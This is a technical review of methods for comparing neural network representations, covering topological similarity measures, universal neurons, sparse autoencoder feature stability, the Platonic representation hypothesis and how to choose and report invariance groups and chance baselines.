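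The line and the half-circle score 1 on both indices. Two points on the half-circle are 2 sin(|x − x′|/2) apart, which increases with |x − x′| over the whole range, so every comparison of distances gives the same result as on the line. The paper cites a theorem that, under suitable conditions, order relations determine a representation up to translation, orthogonal maps and isotropic scaling as the number of inputs grows. This example must violate those conditions, since adding inputs along the line never lowers either score. Inputs that lie on a curve leave most of the activation space empty, so the curve can bend without changing any comparison.

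The triplet index can also miss differences that the quadruplet index detects. Here are the activations of a single neuron in two networks.

| Network | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Truck 1 | Truck 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 10 | 11 |

For each of the four inputs, the distances to the other three have the same order in both networks, so the triplet index is 1. But the cats are closer together than the trucks in the first network and farther apart in the second. The quadruplet index, which compares distances between such separate pairs, is only ⅓.

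### Topological representational similarity analysis

Lin and Kriegeskorte want to keep information about which inputs are neighbours while giving less weight to exact distances. They argue that very small distances may mostly reflect measurement noise. Differences between large distances may matter little for computation, because once a later stage can tell two inputs apart perfectly, moving them farther apart does not help.

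Their method starts with the table of distances between all pairs of inputs, as ordinary representational similarity analysis does. It then applies a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u. A distance d becomes 0 if it is at most l, 1 if it is at least u, and (d − l)/(u − l) if it lies between them. The researcher then compares the transformed tables of two systems. With l at zero and u at the largest distance, the method keeps all the geometry, up to scale. When the thresholds are almost equal, it keeps only a graph of which inputs are neighbours.

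Lin and Kriegeskorte tested whether the transformed tables could be used to match a network layer to the same layer in networks trained from other seeds, and a visual area to the same area in other people's brains. They report that measures sensitive to topology were robust to noise and individual differences, and still distinguished layers and areas very well. This supports discounting some distances, but it does not show that topology alone is enough, because many measures in the family keep part of the geometry.

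Suppose u is 3. One network places cats and dogs 4 apart and trucks 40 from both, while another places all three categories 4 apart. All these distances become 1, so the method can't distinguish the networks if their distances within each category also match. But only the first network represents cats and dogs as more similar to each other than to trucks.

Despite its name, the method does not ignore every continuous invertible map, because stretching the space can move the distance between two inputs across a threshold. Even isotropic scaling changes the result unless the thresholds scale with the distances. The thresholds are therefore part of the definition of similarity. If a researcher chooses them because they identify layers well, that choice should be tested on other data.

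### Representation topology divergence

A finite set of inputs has no loops or connected regions until we choose a threshold distance and connect all points closer than that. Persistent homology, a technique from topological data analysis, raises the threshold through every scale and records the range over which each cluster or hole exists.

Barannikov and colleagues used this idea to compare two representations of the same inputs, with a measure called representation topology divergence. As *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) describes, the measure builds a combined table that contains the smaller of the two distances for each pair of inputs. As the threshold rises, some clusters are still separate in one representation but already connected in the combined table, and there are similar mismatches between holes. The measure adds up the lengths of the threshold ranges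 over which these mismatches last, repeats the comparison with the roles of the two representations reversed, and averages the results.

Suppose the first network places a cat and a dog 1 apart and a truck 5 away from both. The second places the cat and the truck 1 apart and the dog 5 away from both. The combined table has a distance of 1 for cat and dog, 1 for cat and truck, and 5 for dog and truck. At any threshold between 1 and 5, the truck is separate in the first network, but all three inputs are connected in the combined table. This mismatch spans a threshold range of 4, and the reverse comparison also gives 4. The three points form the same triangle in both networks, so a topological comparison that did not track which point belongs to which input would not detect the difference.

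Barannikov and colleagues found that the divergence between trained networks correlated well with how often their predictions disagreed. *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures* (2024) calls this correlation surprising, and both reviews call for further work on it. The correlation does not show that the topological differences cause the disagreements.

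Large changes in geometry can leave the divergence at zero. Bending a straight row of evenly spaced inputs at a right angle in the middle, with the spacing unchanged, brings the two ends about 30% closer together and makes the row vary in two directions instead of one. The divergence between the straight and bent rows is still zero if we measure both on the same scale, because neighbouring inputs become connected at the same threshold and no holes appear.

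### Testing the map on new cases

A researcher who still wants a flexible map can test it on data that was not used to fit it. A lookup table would fail this test, but a random split of the data can make the test too easy. The alignment maps for the randomly initialized Pythia models had perfect accuracy on held-out sentences, but low accuracy when Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for fitting and another for testing. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to identify who receives the object.

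Researchers can further test a map on interventions they didn't use to fit it. For example, they could fit the map by replacing one variable at a time and test it by replacing two together. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* also cites work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a language model would behave on changed versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

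If two networks each give different inputs different representations, some invertible map takes the first network's representation of every input, including new ones, to the second's. Whether a learned map works on new inputs therefore depends on whether the training method can learn such a map from the available examples. A failure can mean that there were too few examples or that the method was unsuitable.

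Two representations can pass this test and still differ substantially. Suppose one network stores two binary properties, a and b, in separate neurons. Another stores a in one neuron and a XOR b (whether a and b differ) in the other. A small nonlinear map can convert either representation into the other and work perfectly on new inputs. But a linear decoder can read b only from the first network, because recovering b from the second requires computing the XOR of its two neurons.

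## Is it neurons, subspaces or features that different networks share?

Researchers who say that networks learn "universal" representations can mean that the networks share individual neurons, the subspace that their neurons span, the features they represent, or the arrangement of the inputs in activation space. A feature here is a property of the input that a network represents with a direction in activation space, which need not be a neuron's axis. Each claim is unaffected by different changes to the activations, so two networks can satisfy one claim but not another.

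| Claim | What two networks share | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | the response profiles of single neurons | order of the neurons, usually also their scale |
| Geometry | the distances between inputs, up to scale | rotation, translation, isotropic scaling |
| Subspace | the column space | any invertible linear map |
| Features | how active each feature is on each input | order and scale of the features, and where their directions lie |
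| Neighbours | which inputs are closest to each other | any change that keeps the same nearest neighbours |

### Which claims imply which

If two networks have the same neurons in a different order, they share a geometry, and if they share a geometry, they share a column space. A shared geometry also implies shared nearest neighbours. None of these implications holds in reverse.

To see where features fit in, write a layer's activations as X = ZD. Each row of Z lists how active every feature is on one input, and each row of D is one feature's direction. Two networks share their features if the same Z fits both, each with its own D. Suppose an invertible linear map A turns X into Y. Then

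Y = XA = Z(DA),

so the features of X also fit Y, with directions DA. A shared geometry or subspace therefore implies that a shared set of features exists. A method for finding features may still choose different sets in the two networks, because stretching some directions changes which errors the method treats as large.

If two networks share features and the rows of D are linearly independent in both, their activations have the same column space, because a linear map can then recover Z from the activations. The rows can't be linearly independent in a network with more features than neurons.

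### Two features and no shared neuron

Suppose two networks represent whether a shape is blue and whether it is square. Network A has one neuron for each feature. Network B has one neuron for the sum of the two features and one for their difference, each divided by √2.

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blue circle | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Red square | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) |
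| Blue square | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

An orthogonal map turns A into B, so CKA and CCA are both 1. A linear readout can recover "blue" from network B along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and "square" along (0.71, −0.71), so the networks share both features and the subspace. But their individual neurons respond differently, and the highest correlation between a neuron in A and one in B is 0.71. If each neuron in B instead combined 64 uncorrelated features with equal weight, its correlation with any neuron in A would be at most 0.125.

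### How many neurons recur?

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four AlexNet image networks from different seeds, with accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other. They matched each unit in one network to the most correlated unit in the same layer of another. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 92% in the fourth layer and fell to 75% in the fifth.

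Matches could be poor because the networks divide the same subspace among different numbers of neurons. If one network uses six filters for faces and the other five, a one-to-one matching has to pair the sixth with something unrelated. Li and colleagues therefore also predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that favoured few nonzero weights. An average of 4.7 units was enough in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They conclude that networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces with different basis vectors. However, predictions for the third to fifth layers were poor even without the penalty, for reasons they did not fully understand. This experiment therefore supports the conclusion only for the first two layers.

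In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most with it over 100 million tokens. From each of these correlations they subtracted a baseline, the neuron's best correlation with random mixtures of each layer's neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference, averaged over the other four models, exceeded 0.5.

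Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium (1.3%) passed the test. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT2-small. The test is demanding, since a neuron with a correlation of 0.6 and a baseline of 0.2 fails it, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold is principled. The rotation tests described earlier detect weaker agreement spread over many neurons, which this count leaves out.

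The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. One was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that such neurons appear early in training, that over 80% remain universal at later stages, and that switching them off significantly raises the model's loss. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, which may explain part of this rise in loss.

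### Shared subspaces in image networks

Chen and Bonner's regressions allow any linear mixing of the predicting network's neurons, so they can find shared directions where neurons don't match. In their study, most principal components of image networks were specific to one network, but a small subset recurred. This held for 20 networks with different seeds, 19 with different architectures and nine trained on different tasks. In a late layer, the 100 most universal components grouped images by meaning. Their arrangement of the images had a correlation of 0.35 with one based on written captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal components.

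Besides linear mixing, this test ignores depth, because Chen and Bonner pooled activations from many layers of the predicting network. Its result also depends on the choice of components. If a network has one shared direction and one private direction with equal variance, principal component analysis can't distinguish them from two equal mixtures of the two. The original directions would have universality scores of 1 and 0, while each mixture would score about 0.71. The number of "universal dimensions" therefore depends on which pair is used, even though the shared subspace is the same. Chen and Bonner leave open whether other coordinates would reveal more universality.

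*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) uses different coordinates for 162 image models. It uses symmetric non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of similarities between images as WWᵀ, where W has no negative entries. Rotating W leaves WWᵀ unchanged but usually creates negative entries, so requiring non-negative entries rules out most rotations. Many of the resulting dimensions recurred across models, though none had a perfect universality score. The more universal dimensions were easier for people to interpret and better at predicting responses in monkey visual cortex. But the dimensions specific to one model contributed just as much to its geometry, so a model can share many meaningful dimensions with others and still differ from them in the distances it assigns between inputs.

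### More features than neurons

Linear comparisons can also miss shared features. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This works if few features are active at once, because the overlaps then cause little interference.

Suppose two networks each represent four features with two neurons, and only one feature is active at a time.

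| Active feature | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Applying a ReLU to each neuron and to its negative recovers all four features perfectly from either network. Yet CKA, the mean squared CCA correlation and the one-to-one matching correlation between the two networks are all 0.5. Network A puts features 1 and 2 in opposite directions along one axis, while network B does this with features 1 and 3. No linear map can turn one arrangement into the other, because it would have to send opposite vectors to perpendicular ones.

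*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives this effect for linear CKA, representational similarity analysis and linear regression. All three depend on G = DDᵀ, the table of inner products between feature directions. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, linear CKA is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two networks' tables, divided by the product of the tables' norms. In the example, only the four diagonal entries contribute to the sum, so CKA is 4/(√8 · √8) = 0.5.

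*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), by Longon, Khosla and colleagues, tests whether undoing superposition raises alignment scores. They trained sparse autoencoders on toy models and compared the autoencoders' codes (the activations of the learned features) instead of the neurons, which typically increased alignment. Linear regression scores between image networks, and between image networks and brains, rose similarly. But a regression can improve just because a larger code gives it more predictors, so the toy models provide clearer evidence of hidden alignment.

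The claim that two networks share features can be very weak. If the dictionary has a separate feature for every input, any two networks share all their features, because Z is then the identity matrix and D is the activation matrix. The claim is informative only if the dictionary has far fewer features than there are inputs, or if the features also work on new inputs.

### Two dictionaries for one network

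A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns both the codes Z and the dictionary D from a network's activations, with only a few of its features, called latents, active on each input. Comparing two dictionaries requires matching their latents, because the order is arbitrary. Training usually fixes the length of each dictionary direction, so scale doesn't matter either. But rotating the codes would mix the latents and generally make them less sparse, so rotation changes a matching score.

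Before comparing dictionaries from different networks, one needs to know how well two dictionaries from the same network agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They found the best one-to-one matching between the latents of two SAEs and counted a latent as shared if the encoder and decoder weights both gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. The shared fraction was 42% for SAEs with 32,000 latents on a layer of Pythia-160M and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

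The share of latents without a match fell only slowly as more seeds were added. With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of one SAE's latents still had no match in any of the others. Many of these unmatched latents were interpretable, so a single SAE misses meaningful features. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard an SAE as a useful way to divide activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses. When SAEs from two different models disagree, the difference may come from the SAEs' random seeds rather than from the models.

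In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to study the latents that fail to recur. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, of which at most 64 could be active at once. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. These unstable latents mattered less for reconstruction and for the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to compensate for their lower activity.

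The unstable latents did not recur individually, but they spanned similar subspaces in different SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs found the 80 features almost every time, while the latents for the other 20 recurred with a probability of only about 0.25. Many sets of directions in a plane can describe the same vectors almost equally well, so the seed determines which set the SAE learns. In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents' subspace had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's width, which makes it much less specific than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that the mechanism in the artificial data explains every unstable latent.

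Agreement between seeds also depends on the type of SAE. In the same layer and at similar sparsity, SAEs that penalize the sum of activations had 81% stable latents and 0.3% unstable ones, but explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Stability alone doesn't make a feature real, since principal component analysis gives the same components every time, but stability is still informative when compared with a control. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, while automatic scores of how well explanations fit the latents could remain high.

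### Are SAE features basic units?

Even a perfectly reproducible dictionary could divide features too finely or too coarsely. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They tested completeness by inserting latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Some of the added latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs had missed information. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in an SAE with 768.

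Larger dictionaries also contain combinations of simpler features. In the example with blue and square shapes, network A's activations for a blue square are (1, 1). An SAE can reconstruct them with two latents, each with an activation of 1, or with a single "blue square" latent in the direction (0.71, 0.71) with an activation of 1.41. The single latent gives a lower sparsity penalty, whether the SAE penalizes the number of active latents or the sum of their activations. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while a large one might learn a latent for each of the nine combinations.

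Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and described each direction with about four of them. For instance, the direction for Albert Einstein combined latents for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many of these breakdowns are incomplete. Still, a language model given descriptions of the parts chose the right original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

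A feature-level comparison depends on dictionary size. If one SAE has separate latents for "blue" and "square" and another has a single latent for "blue square", matching their latents can show a difference even when both SAEs were trained on the same network.

### Matching features across language models

Different models have different activation spaces, so cosine similarity between their feature directions is not meaningful. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) instead paired each sparse autoencoder latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activations correlated most with its own on the same text. They then compared the two models' tables of feature directions, using the paired latents as rows where most studies use inputs.

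For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. Representational similarity analysis gave only 0.195, compared with nearly zero for random pairs. A linear map closely relates the matched directions, but the distances between them agree much less. If a linear map A relates two activation spaces, it also maps the feature directions D to DA. The SVCCA result is therefore evidence that the two models share linear structure, but not that they have the same dictionary.

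These scores typically cover only about 20% of the latent pairs. Lan and colleagues dropped latents that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. Removing the punctuation latents significantly raised the scores. Lan and colleagues also compared groups of related latents. The emotion group had an SVCCA of 0.83 between two Pythia models, but the country group did not differ significantly from random pairings between two Gemma models. They conclude that features are "weakly universal", with a notable share specific to each SAE.

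*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) avoids separate dictionaries by training adapters that map several language models into a common space, then training one SAE there. The SAE trained on four models also reconstructed a fifth well, leaving only 10.6% of the variance unexplained. For 590 candidate features, the inputs that activated each feature most strongly in different models had a median Jaccard overlap of 0.57. A seed can no longer give each model a different dictionary, but the adapters may create some of the agreement, since their purpose is to make the models compatible.

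### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known universality claim is about the geometry of representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They describe a representation by its Gram matrix, so rotating the representation does not affect their claim. One of their explanations is the proposal, discussed earlier, that demanding tasks have few solutions. They apply it to models that must solve many tasks at once.

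Huh and colleagues' main measure ignores much more than rotations. For each input, it finds the k nearest neighbours in each network and calculates the fraction that the two networks share. Among 78 image models, those that performed better on a range of tasks were more alike. Huh and colleagues also compared image models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours for the captions matched an image model's neighbours for the pictures.

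*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* retested this trend after correcting for chance similarity. If two layers of width d contain independent random numbers for n inputs, their linear CKA is about d/(d + n). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for a width of 1,024 and 0.8 for a width of 4,096, so larger models can look more alike just because they are wider. The expected overlap between sets of k nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours. Reporting the best score over all pairs of layers also tends to raise the scores of deeper models, because they have more pairs.

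The correction shuffles the inputs of one model many times and recomputes the score, including the search over layers. If τ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero when s is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 with τ at 0.5 becomes 0.2.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models and measured how strongly each score followed the language models' ability.

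| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Much of the apparent convergence in overall geometry therefore came from model size, though some correlation remains. A version of CKA that considers only nearby inputs also showed no alignment after calibration. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. The paper calls this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

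The paper also says that convergence in overall geometry implies convergence in neighbours, which is true for an exact match but not for a high CKA. If the inputs form two distant clusters, two networks can have a CKA close to 1 while arranging the inputs inside each cluster in unrelated ways. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Neighbour overlap uses only the identities of the closest inputs, while CKA uses the size of every similarity. The triplet index, which compares the order of distances at all scales, could help show whether the models also agree on the order of large distances.

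*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) accepts that better models have more similar representations, but notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. It also argues that the models alone are unlikely to explain the similarity, since representations also depend on the inputs.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) shows that neighbour overlap depends heavily on the inputs. The original comparison of images and text used 1,024 pairs. As Koepke and colleagues added more pairs, the overlap collapsed unless they increased k, the number of neighbours compared, in proportion. In a small, varied collection, the nearest neighbours of a dog photograph may be other animals, so two models can agree by grouping animals together. In a collection of a million images, the ten nearest neighbours might all be dogs of the same breed in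 similar poses, and agreeing on them requires much finer distinctions. They found that image and text models share coarse categories of meaning, but neither stronger language models nor more detailed captions produced fine-grained agreement.

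## How should one choose and report the invariance for a given comparison?

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trace much of the dispute over the Platonic hypothesis to researchers testing claims of different strength on the same models. For example, two models can agree on nearest neighbours but differ in the distances to those neighbours. It therefore helps to state the claim before choosing a measure and to derive the invariance from that claim.

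### From the claim to the group

1. Write down the sentence that a high score should support, naming the networks, the layer and the kind of inputs.
2. List the changes of coordinates that would leave this sentence true.
3. Check the list against the layer and the intended reader. For a claim about function, it has to include every change that the neighbouring weights can absorb. For a claim about decoding, it has to include every change that the decoder can undo at no cost.
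4. Choose the narrowest group that contains the whole list.
5. Try the measure on pairs of networks with a known answer.

If two layers match under a small group, they also match under every group that contains it, so the smallest group supports the strongest claim of similarity. But two layers that differ even after the best linear map also differ after the best rotation, so someone who wants to show a difference should use the largest group of transformations that a critic could call irrelevant.

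*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) uses orthogonal maps by default because they preserve the distances within each model. This is reasonable for claims about geometry, but it assumes that the neuron axes don't matter. The transformations on the list can also generate a much larger group than expected. For example, orthogonal maps, isotropic scaling and doubling one neuron's activity together generate every invertible linear map. In that case, it may be better to split the claim in two.

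The simplest test with a known answer compares a layer with an altered copy of itself. A change inside the group should leave the score perfect, and a change that makes the sentence false should lower it. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built harder tests from trained networks in *ReSi*. In one, they trained some networks on correct labels and others on partly or fully random labels, then checked whether each measure rated networks trained on the same kind of labels as more alike. Across six tests of 24 measures on image, language and graph data, no measure was consistently best. Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

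Two of the 24 measures are versions of the Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale each matrix to norm 1. The unscaled version scored 0.86 at grouping BERT models by how random their training labels were, and the scaled version scored 0.49, where 1 is perfect. For one type of graph network, the unscaled version had a correlation of −0.18 with differences between the networks' outputs, and the scaled version had a correlation of 0.63. Ignoring isotropic scaling, as most researchers do without giving a reason, can therefore remove relevant information in one comparison and irrelevant variation in another.

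### Four comparisons

| Comparison | Changes to ignore | Sentence that a good match would support |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU hidden layers from two seeds | permutation with positive rescaling | "On these images, most neurons in one network have a counterpart in the other." |
| Residual streams of two language models of different width | orthogonal maps and isotropic scaling | "The two models place these prompts at similar relative distances." |
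| A base model and its fine-tuned version | none | "On these prompts, fine-tuning changed the activations little." |
| A network and brain recordings | the maps that relate one brain to another | "On these images, the layer and the brain area predict each other as well as two people's areas do." |

If a claim about two ReLU layers concerns single neurons, the researcher can use the one-to-one matching correlation, which is unaffected by the reordering and positive rescaling that neighbouring weights can absorb. Neurons that stay silent on all the test images have undefined correlations, so the researcher has to leave them out and report how many there were. A low score would not show that the layers contain different information, because a rotation alone can cause it. To claim that the next layer could use either representation, the researcher would need to allow invertible linear maps and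 run a stitching test.

**Residual streams.** With RMSNorm, each model's residual stream can be rotated independently without changing the model's function. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that aligning two matrices directly requires equal numbers of neurons. If the widths differ, one can add columns of zeros to the narrower matrix, which changes no distances, or use CKA, which works for any widths.

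In *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023) compared the last layers of 11 models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used only the final token of each prompt, because the models split text into different tokens and the rows of their activation matrices would not otherwise have corresponded. They ran the comparison with and without invariance to translation, because shifting the activations can change the output if the final classifier has no bias, and the results were similar. Four measures that were all invariant to rotation and scaling often disagreed about which models were alike, so a report has to name the measure's formula as well as its invariance group. The rank correlation between these measures averaged 0.35 on commonsense questions and 0.65 on programming tasks.

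Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so each neuron in the fine-tuned model developed from the neuron in the same position in the base model. One can therefore subtract the two activation matrices directly and divide the norm of the difference by the norm of the base activations. Aligning the matrices first could hide changes that fine-tuning made. In the earlier example with four inputs, rotating the layer by 45 degrees leaves CKA at 1, but the direct difference is 77% of the base norm. If the later weights have hardly changed, this rotation will change the values that later layers compute.

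Reporting the Procrustes distance as well shows how much of the change a rotation could explain. The case for skipping alignment is weaker if the developers replaced a layer or trained for so long that little of the original model remains. The direct difference also describes a change in one set of weights, which does not necessarily change what the model computes.

The symmetries of a brain area are unknown, so comparisons of brain recordings rely on the empirical transform class, which ridge regression approximated best for fMRI. Researchers have to fit the maps in both directions, test them on new images, and use the scores between people as the benchmark.

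Flexible maps can also make rival models harder to tell apart. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) fitted linear maps from the features of several networks to human judgments of which object is the odd one out. The correlations between the networks' distance matrices were typically 0.2 to 0.5 before fitting, and the networks' geometries were much more similar afterward. The study used judgments rather than brain recordings, but a linear map fitted to voxels could have the same effect.

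### Reporting several groups at once

A score under one group doesn't show which differences remain or which ones the alignment removed. A nested report gives the scores under permutations, orthogonal maps and all linear maps, each set containing the one before. For example, in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) aligned pairs of separately trained models and measured the average distance remaining between corresponding activations, as a fraction of the representation's diameter.

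| Pair | Permutation | Rotation, translation and scaling | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M language models | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Allowing unequal stretching removes two thirds of the remaining error for the pair of masked autoencoders (networks that fill in hidden parts of images), but only about 15% for the other two pairs. This suggests that stretching is a major difference only between the autoencoders. But the table has no chance levels, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from linear maps being more flexible.

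A more flexible map can score higher even when two layers have nothing in common. Suppose two layers of 100 neurons each contain independent random numbers for 1,000 inputs. We fit the best permutation, orthogonal map and linear map from one layer to the other, then compute the cosine between the mapped and actual activations, treating each centered matrix as one long vector. The expected score is about 0.07 for the permutation, 0.27 for the orthogonal map and 0.32 for the linear map. If we apply the same fitted maps to new inputs, all three scores are close to zero.

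Fitting on some inputs and testing on others is therefore essential. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* does this even for soft matching, averaging scores over five splits of the data. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, used half of the CIFAR-100 test images to find the best rotation between ResNet-18 networks trained from different seeds. On the other half, they measured the reliability of each coordinate, the share of its variation between images that would recur after retraining. It was 0.003 without alignment and 0.813 with it. Comparing coordinates by position is therefore meaningless here, though the result doesn't show whether a permutation would have been enough.

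The invented scores below show how to use a nested report to answer that question. Each pair of layers has 100 neurons, with 1,000 inputs for fitting and 1,000 others for testing.

| Pair | Permutation | Orthogonal | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Chance, on new inputs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Chance, on the fitting inputs | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

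With the linear score alone, pairs A, B and C would look equally similar. In pair A, the neurons match, and the larger groups score slightly lower because they also fit noise. In pair B, the layers have the same geometry along different axes. In pair C, a linear decoder could find much the same information in both layers, but that information accounts for very different amounts of variance in each. Pair D shares a little linear structure, and without new inputs its linear score would be hard to distinguish from chance. A low score in every column could also mean that a nonlinear map relates the layers.

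Comparisons that use linear maps should report the scores in both directions or the lower of the two. The chance level comes from shuffling one network's inputs, as in the calibration described earlier, and refitting the map each time. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* warns that ordinary shuffling is not valid for inputs that come in groups, such as frames from the same video. For such inputs, the shuffles have to preserve the grouping, and no group should be split between the fitting and test sets.

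CKA needs a chance baseline even though it fits no map. Shi and colleagues show that its exact average over all shuffles of n inputs is √(R_X R_Y)/(n − 1), where R is the participation ratio of a layer's centered Gram matrix. A wide layer dominated by a few outlier dimensions can therefore have a lower chance level than a narrower layer with evenly spread variance. Debiased CKA averages zero over these shuffles for every pair of layers.

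Searching for the best layer makes the baseline harder to choose. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* calibrates the maximum over all pairs of layers, because calibrating each pair separately still leaves the result inflated. But Shi and colleagues found that the chance level of this maximum depends mostly on the layers with the highest participation ratios, and can rise faster with model size than the score does. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibration turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When they compared language models at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its original sign. The evidence against convergence in overall geometry is therefore weaker than it seemed. Choosing the layers before the analysis avoids the search.

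### Which inputs to compare

The invariance group acts on the columns of the activation matrix, so it can't correct a poor choice of rows. Khaous and Wisniewski measured the effect of that choice in their October 2026 study of vowels. Using recordings in 15 languages, they averaged each of 27 representations over all instances of a vowel. They then correlated the distances between vowels with distances based on the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. The median correlation was 0.90 for pretrained speech and audio models, 0.85 for simple spectral features and 0.50 for untrained networks.

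To vary the rows, they drew 500 random subsets of the 28 English vowel categories at each of several sizes and recomputed the gap between two representations. The average gap, about 0.06, hardly depended on subset size. The choice of vowels mattered less in larger subsets, with the standard deviation of the gap falling from 0.144 for five vowels to 0.047 for 12 and 0.023 for 20. The shift of 0.146 reported earlier is the average difference in the gap between two subsets of five vowels.

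The title *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* is too strong for rankings of models. Among 16 trained and spectral representations, the rankings from two random subsets of 14 vowels had a correlation of 0.84. Switching from representational similarity analysis to Procrustes changed the ranking more, with a correlation of 0.64. The choice of vowels mattered more than the choice of measure only when there were very few vowels, with a correlation of 0.31 for subsets of five. The subset experiment also covers only English vowels, and its result on the gap comes from a single pair of representations.

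Other choices favoured some models over others. Merging the 28 categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average, but those of the six strongest by only 0.03. Letting each model use its best layer accounted for 46% of the reported advantage of deep models. No summary of the vowel set predicted its effect well, so Khaous and Wisniewski recommend listing every category and the rule for including recordings.

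The choice of inputs can also make different systems look alike. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) simulated two systems that process the same two input features. The similarity of two representations depends on the distance between the inputs in one system and on the angle between them in the other. The two geometries were highly correlated for a set of birds and bicycles, where distance and angle happened to agree, but the correlation was low for dogs and airplanes. A narrower invariance group would not necessarily have revealed the difference for birds and bicycles, because the geometries are similar on those inputs.

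### Symmetries in the inputs

A set of inputs can have symmetries of its own. For example, a set containing an image at every angle stays the same if we rotate every image by the same angle. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth showed in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (May 2026) that such symmetries can make equivalent networks look different.

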